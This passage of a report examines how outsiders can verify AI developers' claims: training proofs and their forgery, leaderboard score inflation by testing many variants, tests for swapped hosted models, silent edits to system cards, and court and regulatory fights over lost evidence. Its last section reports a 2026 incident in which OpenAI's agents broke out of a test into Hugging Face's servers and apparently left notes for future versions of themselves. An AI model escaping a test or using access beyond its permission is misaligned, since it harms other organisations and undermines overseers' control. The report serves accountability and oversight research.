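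A developer can still leave out some runs, because an exact record of one run doesn't show how many others there were. Donaghy and colleagues describe earlier runs that became unstable, but a less open developer could omit such runs.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) offer a method that uses fewer resources and keeps more of the training private. The recorder runs on the developer's own machines, so it is not an outside witness, despite the name. At every update, it computes a short fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and adds both to a signed hash chain. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. Afterwards, a verifier can ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

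If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated as a check, 300 false updates have about a 5% chance of all going undetected, while a single false update has a 99% chance. Checking a larger share of updates takes more computing.

The fast version also depends on the developer being unable to copy or alter a small, deliberately obscured program that signs the record. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It is a weak point when the developer is the suspect, because the developer has the program on its own computers and can study it for as long as it likes. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces this assumption with cryptographic proofs.

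### Cryptographic proofs and protected processors

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarises a design called ZkAudit, in which the developer first publishes a commitment to its dataset and weights, which works like a hash that reveals nothing about them. The developer then proves that training on that exact dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later ask a question about the hidden data, such as whether it contains a certain book, and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct.

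This would solve the confidentiality problem, but proofs of training require a lot of computation because a run consists of many thousands of dependent steps. Newer systems combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also describes a proof that doesn't require more computation as the number of steps grows. It shows only that the model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose. That may establish that the model is good, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the developer used pirated books to train it.

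A developer that has to remove data could preserve the data's effect and still correctly prove every training step. It would train on permitted batches chosen to imitate the effect of the forbidden ones. *zkUnlearner* (2025) treats this as an attack and proposes defences against two known methods of finding such batches.

Protected processors, which the previous section described for cloud services, could produce similar evidence without the heavy mathematics by signing the hashes of the training program, the dataset and the finished weights together. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training from its gradients, cites a 2024 design called Laminator that uses such hardware to support statements about a model's properties. The regulator would have to trust both the chip maker and the protection of a machine in the developer's own building. It would also have to check the starting weights,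 since the developer could train on the books elsewhere and use the protected machine only for the last part of training.

The designers of the software methods have tested them on models of very different sizes:

| Method | Model size in tests | Reported cost | What the verifier has to see or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Small image classifiers | Storage for snapshots, plus repeated steps | Data, snapshots and settings |
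| Proof-of-training-data | 124 million weights in the main tests | 1.3% of training compute, before any retraining | Data, snapshots and code |
| Exact replay (OPEN-1B) | 1.61 billion | About 5 times ordinary training | Everything, which is public |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 2.02 billion | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | The obscured program, in the fast version |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each update | 10 million, in an example that Liu and Sharma cite | Less than a second per update | The proof and the published commitments |

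The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these. A large developer could plausibly accept Liu and Sharma's low overhead, but few would accept a fivefold cost for a model that takes months to train.

### Evidence in the weights

Outsiders can refute some false accounts of training without any record from the developer. Suppose a developer says it trained its model from scratch, but it started from another company's downloadable model. The original is public, so the developer cannot alter every copy of it.

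*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models began from separate random weights. A program makes altered copies of the models, for example by reordering interchangeable units inside a network, which doesn't change its behaviour. If the two models were unrelated, these copies would be just as likely as the originals. The program then compares the similarity of the original pair with that of each altered version. If the original pair is more similar than all of 999 altered versions, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, which means that unrelated models would produce such a result at most once in a thousand tests.

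The researchers compared 21 downloadable models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when one of the models had had a lot of further training. An investigator can choose the rate of false alarms in advance, but should set it much lower than 1 in 1,000 before comparing a suspect model with hundreds of others.

These exact error rates depend on assumptions about how the models were built and trained. A developer that restructures its model to hide where it came from violates those assumptions. The researchers have a second test for such cases. It has no guaranteed error rate, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments, and it can also show which parts of two models are related.

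Both tests require the weights of both models. If the suspect sells access only through a cloud service, the regulator has to ask for the weights and make sure they belong to the model that customers use. The tests also don't examine training data. A developer that starts from random weights and trains on another model's answers would pass, because its weights did start separately.

The order of the training data can also provide evidence. Liu and Sharma cite work from 2025 by Kuditipudi and colleagues as evidence that language models learn the rough order of their training data. If a developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should show no trace of that order, so a match suggests that the suspect model descends from the developer's. The test requires the original order and a way to measure how well the suspect model predicts each text. Liu and Sharma point out that a model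 can retain traces of all the declared data in the right order and still have been trained on undeclared data.

Zhang and colleagues describe a dispute that shows the limits of proof-of-learning records as evidence. Two hospitals share patient data so that each can train its own diagnostic model. Hospital A trains a good one, and hospital B obtains the weights and claims to have trained it. Each hospital submits a proof-of-learning record, and both pass verification.

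Hospital A can say its record is the real one, but so can B, which had the same data and a plausible reason to train a model. Comparing the datasets may not help either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a forgery succeeded even when the forger's dataset shared no images with the original, so the verifier could not tell which dataset had been altered. An independence test doesn't help because there is only one set of weights.

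B can forge the order of the data too, although that order looks like more promising evidence. The model should retain traces of A's order and not of one that B invented, but B also has the weights, so it can measure those traces and write down an order to fit. Jia and colleagues recommended timestamping the encrypted record, and Hospital A's best evidence would be a timestamp from before B could have obtained the model. If A never got one, the verifier may have to rely on other evidence, such as bills for computing time or testimony from the people who did the work.

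## Selective reporting and changing versions in what developers publish, 2023–2026

Most customers, journalists and officials know a model through what its developer publishes: a version name, a table of test scores, the company's safety policy, and a *model card* or *system card*, which describes the model and the tests the developer ran on it. The developer usually keeps these documents on its own website and can change them at any time.

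### The best of 27

Test scores can mislead even when every published number is true. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who each type a request and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. The leaderboard assigns each model a strength π and assumes that model A beats model B with probability πA/(πA + πB). It converts these strengths to points, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now use these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

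*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names, and could then publish only the best score. Shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten such variants.

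The leaderboard removes contests with unreleased models from the data it publishes, so nobody could have counted these variants from that data. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from the live website between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to name their developers. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so the counts are approximate. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

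To see what such testing can do, suppose the fictional developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. Let σ be the standard deviation of this noise, and let Φ(x) be the probability that one variant scores less than x standard deviations above the true value, assuming the noise follows a normal distribution. The probability that all 27 do so is Φ(x)²⁷. This equals one half when

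Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, which gives x ≈ 1.95.

Half the time, the best of the 27 variants scores at least 1.95σ too high, which a single variant would do only about once in forty attempts. The best variant's average excess is 2.00σ.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an idea of σ. They submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling the leaderboard. It scored 1052 once and 1069 the other time, and four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, σ was about 11 points, and the excess grows with the number of variants like this:

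| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if σ is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places. A timestamp on the winning score wouldn't help, because the reader needs to know how many variants there were. Timestamps failed for the same reason when the developer stamped several reports and revealed one.

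### The leaderboard's reply

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can test many variants and keep the highest-scoring one can raise its score through noise alone.

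LMArena's better argument is that the excess from lucky early votes shrinks as more votes come in. Visitors keep voting after a model's release, and the developer's choice of variant doesn't bias the new votes. Suppose the winning variant's 22 extra points came from its first 1,000 votes. After 9,000 more, those early votes make up a tenth of the total, and the excess falls to about 2 points. LMArena estimates an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as votes accumulate. The distortion is largest around the launch, when a new model gets the most attention.

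The two sides also disagreed about a simulation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points in its section summary, but at about 50 points for twenty variants in the main text. The first figure may be left over from an earlier version. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread between the simulated variants arbitrarily, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The objection is fair, and the calculation from the identical copies is better evidence because it uses measured noise.

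Real variants also differ in quality, so the highest score often belongs to a model that visitors really do prefer. LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This works only if the developer releases the model that earned the score. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score in such a table may be accurate, but no single model achieved them all. LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

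LMArena denies that it had a secret policy. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, had published its testing rules on 1 March 2024. But in its 2025 reply, LMArena promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test several variants before release. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a copy of the rules on its old blog, now contains that statement, which LMArena presumably added after the dispute. Checking what the rules were in March 2025 therefore requires a copy from that time.

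The leaderboard LMArena, now called Arena, has since become more open. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It has kept a public log of changes to its methods since September 2025. Under rules updated on 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it takes the model off the leaderboard until it has tested the released one. Differences are hard to find, however, when the developer offers the model only through its own servers.

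### Which model is answering?

A published content address doesn't help a customer of a hosted model, because she has no files to hash. Hashing the answers doesn't work either, since most services choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently.

A service may have ordinary reasons to change a model. It can store the weights with fewer digits, which engineers call *quantization*, to save memory and money. It can also add a watermark to the text, train the model further, or introduce a bug, and keep the old name throughout. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that a customer can use without the service's help. For a model with public weights, it works roughly like this:

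1. The customer sends the service 25 prompts, about ten times each, and saves the answers.
2. She runs the published model herself, with the same prompts and settings, and saves those answers too.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions where both have the same character.
4. She computes D = (average matches between two of her own answers) + (average matches between two of the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between one of each).

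If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. If answers from the same source match in 120 places on average and answers from different sources match in 100, D is 120 + 120 − (2 × 100) = 40. To test whether chance could explain that, she shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes D each time. If the shuffled sets almost never give a value as high as 40, the service is probably running something else.

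In trials with known changes, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model, using ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate. It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with a completely different one, the test always detected the change, but it missed about a quarter of swaps between closely related Llama models.

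They then tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed using techniques that could alter the answers. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed.

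A failed test doesn't show what the service changed or why. Passing proves even less, because a dishonest service could recognise a well-known set of test prompts and send only those to the right model. The test is therefore more reliable when customers use their own prompts, which the method allows.

If a model's weights are secret, the customer has nothing to run in step 2. She can instead use answers she saved earlier from the same service, which makes her a custodian of part of the model's history. If she saved 250 answers in March, she can find out in June whether the model has changed. Nobody can check for changes from a period when no customer saved answers. The test also cannot show that the March model was the one described in the developer's system card.

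*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same method to *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The researchers tested eight model configurations from three such services, using mathematics and science questions and two sets of harmful requests. They compared the answers with those from the official service and used a separate method that identifies a model by its typical replies. Both methods suggested that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" did not behave like the official models.

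The false-alarm rate was 5% per test. If the researchers ran all eight configurations on all four sets of questions, they would expect one or two false alarms among the 32 tests even if every service were honest. Agreement between the two methods is therefore better evidence than a single failed test. The researchers also warn that passing does not prove that a service is faithful. Their results cannot show whether the official service runs the model its developer describes, because they used that service as the reference.

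Cryptographic proofs could settle the question, but only if the service cooperates and has the computing time to produce them. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

### Announced changes and silent edits

Developers also change what they have written about their models. This is good record-keeping when they make a correction with a date and a note, but not when they rewrite the record silently.

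OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 with a system card containing the statement "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Frontier models are the most capable AI systems, and companies' safety commitments often apply only to them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the statement within hours, "for reasons unclear". OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes the model as a research preview and reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models.

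The deletion may have been harmless, for example if someone had written the sentence carelessly and a colleague noticed. But both versions date from the same day, so a reader can't tell from the date on a copy which version it is. The change is public knowledge because people outside OpenAI read the card in its first hours and saved the original wording.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a different case because the company publishes its version history. The policy's third level of protections, ASL-3, includes measures against theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about who those measures had to stop. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated insiders", a group that critics took to include any employee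 with access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic disclosed the change, listing it under its date and attaching a changelog to the policy. The dispute was over the company's description of it as a minor revision. About a week later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections, and critics complained that it had lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. Readers can judge the complaint because both versions and the date are available.

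Another change was harder to find. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for the next level, ASL-4, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 protections. In May 2025 a freelance journalist's article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, argued that the company might have abandoned this promise. Anthropic's side replied that the current policy did specify ASL-4 thresholds and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against them. This reply does not establish whether Anthropic had defined the tests by the time it had promised.

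The article now begins with a correction explaining that Anthropic's version history does not explicitly highlight the change to the ASL-4 promise, but that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discusses it. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but in a place that a journalist writing about the subject could miss. Whether readers learn of a change from the version history depends on what the company thinks is worth including there. In 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy, a much bigger change than the footnote, and announced it openly in a separate post, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

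Critics of developers revise their work too. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that "one provider" tested 27 variants, while another version names Meta. Both versions are public, so anyone can compare them.

### Archives and trackers

To expose a silent edit, someone needs a copy of the page from before the change. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine store dated copies of pages. If an archive has the old wording from 1 May and the new wording from 20 May, the developer must have made the change between those dates.

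The main gap in web archives' records is the time between visits. If a system card is online for four hours before the developer edits it, an archive that visits once a day at a random time has a one in six chance of saving the first version. If it misses that version, its copies will contain only the edited text, with no sign that the page changed. Anyone can ask the Wayback Machine to save a page immediately, but people usually think to do this only when they expect a change.

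A developer can also keep its pages out of archives by blocking the programs that collect copies, or ask an archive to remove copies it already has. A server can show an archive one page and readers in another country a different one, called a split view, and the archive would preserve only the version it received. Archives often have trouble with pages that require a login or load their text through scripts. Most archives don't submit their collections to outside witnesses, so readers have to trust that the archive hasn't altered a copy or its date.

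Policy trackers visit fewer pages and show what changed between visits. ConductAtlas, for example, numbers the versions it stores and marks each sentence as added, removed or modified. On 5 September 2026 it recorded a change to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, but only links to other pages differed. ConductAtlas classed the change as low severity and noted that the safety assessment had not changed.

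The tracker ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed a link titled "The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead" from the GPT-5.5 card and added one about a newer model. Its summary, which appears to be automated, describes this as removing references to past security incidents. More likely, the website's menu shows recent posts and a new one had replaced an old one. When a tracker reports every such change, readers can easily overlook the important ones, and summaries like this can make routine updates look like concealment.

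An archive can hold only what the developer once put online, so even one that had saved the leaderboard every minute would have no scores for the 26 variants that the fictional developer never released.

### Registering a test before the result

Medicine has had the same problem with omitted results. A researcher who measures many outcomes in a drug trial can report only the one that looks best. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck under the usual two-sided 5% standard. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. In real trials the outcomes are related, which lowers the figure, but the researcher still has several chances to find a benefit by luck.

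Registering a trial in advance removes that choice. Before the results are in, the researcher enters the trial in a public register and names its *primary outcome*, the one measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. A 1997 US law created such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and major journals later refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year.

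| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials could have reported a success, depending on whether the two real successes are among the twelve. That would be 48% to 56%, almost the same rate as before 2000.

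Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had registered in advance, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market, although the trials mostly tested treatments that doctors already knew. The institute had become more involved in designing trials, and journals had introduced stricter reporting standards.

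The data rule out some other explanations for the drop from 57% to 8%. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparison treatments do not explain it. Companies helped pay for 23 of the 25 later trials or supplied the drugs, which should have made the results more favourable if it had any effect. A later review, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials across medicine (about 28%). Compared with that, the success rate of the earlier heart trials looks unusually high and that of the later ones unusually low. Registration is probably part of the reason for the drop, but the study does not show how large a part.

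Before running an AI test, the developer would register the hash of the model, the questions, the scoring method and the number of variants. But a developer can run a safety test in secret in an afternoon and register it once the result is known. A researcher could hardly do this with a large heart trial, which needs hospitals and hundreds of patients. Registration is therefore most useful for AI tests that need somebody outside the company, such as those that use the secret questions described earlier.

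Developers cannot supply the votes on Chatbot Arena themselves. Its operators already know how many variants each company has submitted and how each one scored. Singh and colleagues recommend that they publish all of these scores, with no option to withdraw them, and limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. The operators could do both without new technology.

A developer could still narrow down its variants before submitting any. Singh and colleagues used ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions judged by an AI model instead of human voters, and report that its results correlate at 98.6% with the real leaderboard. LMArena replies that a fixed set of questions with no human votes does not represent its leaderboard. But if the correlation is close to that high, a company could try a hundred variants on its own computers and submit only the best one, and Arena's complete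 public record would show only one test.

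## Courts and regulators that depend on the subject's own files, 2023–2026

Customers and journalists can save only what a developer publishes, while a court or regulator can also demand private files and punish a company that withholds them. In most cases, though, the company under suspicion searches its own files and decides which ones the request covers.

### Twenty feet missing from Cruise's report

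On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. But Cruise did not give everyone the same account:

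| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator | A video call in which the part with the dragging did not play, a spoken summary and a written report that both left it out, and a copy of the full video later that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video, though a forensic review could not establish which one, and no spoken mention of the dragging |
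| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| Journalists | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian |

Government agencies ended up with different information about the dragging, whether or not anyone at Cruise planned it. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

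Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise's staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself", but poor internet connections disrupted it in three of the meetings. This account is believable because Cruise sent the video to NHTSA the same day, which a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to do.

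The internet connection is a weaker excuse for the written report, which did not depend on one. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), NHTSA's rules called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's description omitted the dragging, and the company did not correct this in a second report ten days after the crash. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the third report, due after 30 days, mentioned it.

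In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and report to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement.

The wording of NHTSA's rules helped make this a criminal case. NHTSA had specifically asked what happened after the crash, so an answer that left out the dragging was false, whereas the same omission from a voluntary statement might only have been unhelpful. A regulator that asks an AI developer for "relevant test results" leaves more room for argument than one that asks for every test run on a model, with its date and result.

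Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM, and did not interview the regulators. Smith observes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss GM's. The firm could see which employees had opened Cruise's incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photos showing that the car had moved. Cruise accepted the findings, and nine people left the company that December because of its response to the crash.

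### The crash data that Tesla could not find

The two sides in *Benavides v. Tesla* disagreed for years about whether Tesla had the crucial data, whereas Cruise never denied having its video. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a junction at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and the driver had reached down for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

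Within minutes, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for the package, Tesla said it could not find it. The lawyers' experts then recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, where deleted files can survive until something overwrites them. Tesla eventually acknowledged that it had a copy on its servers.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled it clumsily but had not deliberately concealed anything. On 1 August 2025, a jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury was deciding about Autopilot and how Tesla had marketed it, so the size of the award does not show what the jurors thought of the missing data. Tesla said after the trial that it would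 appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

The plaintiffs could prove their point because a piece of hardware survived outside Tesla's control. A model that runs in its developer's data centre leaves no comparable hardware in anyone else's hands, so if the developer says it can't find a log, the other side has no device to search for a copy.

### Deleted chats and deleted books

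The New York copyright cases against OpenAI show what a court can do when the company owns all the hardware. *The New York Times*, other publishers and groups of authors are suing OpenAI for training models on their work. The publishers wanted to see users' chats to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers suing it argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the chat logs it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, with a few exceptions.

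The parties next argued over who would search the chats. OpenAI had prepared a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but wanted to hand over only the chats it judged relevant. Judge Wang ordered it to provide the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

With the whole sample, the publishers can count for themselves how many chats reproduced their articles. If one in 100,000 did, they should find about 200. The sample will also contain chats that did not, which OpenAI will want to cite. But it cannot include chats that OpenAI erased before the order.

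The authors suing OpenAI are looking for evidence about two older collections of training data, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed them with about 67 billion tokens between them. The authors allege that the collections came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. OpenAI deleted its copies in 2022, before the first of these lawsuits. It said it did so because it no longer used them, then argued that the discussions behind the decision were confidential legal advice.

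In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. She found that OpenAI could not give a reason for the deletion and then withhold evidence about that reason. OpenAI said it would appeal. The messages may show why it deleted the collections, but they cannot fully replace the files. The authors knew which collections to ask about partly because OpenAI had named them in a published paper, and its more recent papers include far less detail about training data.

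The date of the deletion also matters. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act on lost electronic files only if the party should have kept them for a lawsuit it was involved in or could foresee. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the files were damaging, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Zhao left open whom the doubt should count against in the earlier example of an AI agent's missing permission log. In a US federal court, that depends largely on the party's intent, which is difficult to prove without the file.

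Publishers suing OpenAI searched its training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased some of the publishers' saved work. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure. The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a system change the publishers had requested.

### Preservation demands in 2026

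In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They listed eleven categories of evidence to preserve, including internal reviews, any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself, and staff complaints about testing.

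A letter like this puts the company on notice, so it can't easily claim later that it didn't foresee a dispute, but it doesn't have the force of a court order. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to "spoliation sanctions", which are penalties for destroying or losing evidence. According to The Straits Times' *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack*, a spokesperson for Alabama's attorney general said OpenAI had not responded to the letter. OpenAI had told another news outlet that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities.

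Alabama then issued a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) anticipates several of the manoeuvres in this report:

- **Revision.** OpenAI must supply every earlier version of each document, and any copy with a different edit or note counts as a separate document.
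- **Silent edits to web pages.** The subpoena refers to OpenAI's blog post about the incident as it stood on 6 August, and to Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on 19 August.
- **Loss and destruction.** For each relevant document that no longer exists, OpenAI must give its author, date and contents, name whoever destroyed it, and explain when, how and why.
- **Selective omission.** OpenAI must identify any document it withholds as legally privileged. The people who compiled its response must also sign an affidavit of compliance.

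The demand is careful, but OpenAI still has to carry it out. An employee can describe a lost document only if somebody remembers it or another file mentions it. An order to preserve records also can't produce records that never existed. The attorneys general's letter quotes a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. If those systems were also supposed to keep the logs, those tests may have left nothing to preserve.

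Members of Congress asked for more but had less power to get it. In a letter of 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and more than two dozen colleagues asked OpenAI to release the incident's logs to the public and answer 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had "failed to release the logs like the letter asked". He also wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June in a footnote, without describing them or saying how many there were.

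OpenAI pointed Casar to its own account and to reports by two research groups that it had allowed to examine some of the records. According to Casar, the records they saw covered 26 June to 13 July, but Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had provided data from a single week. He asked OpenAI whether the groups had received unrestricted logs for the whole operation and, if not, why.

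Publishing such logs on the open web could expose working methods of attack, stolen passwords and other companies' data. OpenAI could still give a full copy to a regulator or a congressional committee under confidentiality rules. But Casar could only request the logs, because an individual member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena.

Casar made the same complaint to Anthropic, which had disclosed three incidents of its own. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not release its logs either. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and Casar asked which models and dates these covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. The models and dates matter because a count of incidents means little unless the reader knows which runs were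 searched.

More authorities have since sought information from OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California's attorney general subpoenaed it at the end of September. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had already published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also served a subpoena, a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

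### What AI laws make companies keep

A statute can require a company to create and keep records before anything goes wrong, whereas a subpoena comes afterward. The EU AI Act imposes this duty for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device.

Article 12 requires that such a system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow major changes and monitor how the system works. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

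Articles 18, 19 and 26(6) divide custody of the records between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Rule | Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Who may see it |
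|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality-control documents | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs | Provider, if it controls them | 6 months | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Automatic logs | Deployer, if it controls them | 6 months | National authorities, with which deployers must cooperate |
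| California's SB 53 | Unredacted text of published safety documents | Developer | 5 years | The public sees the redacted version |
| US broker-dealer rule 17a-4 | Trading records and business messages | Broker-dealer | 3 or 6 years for most records | Financial regulators' examiners |

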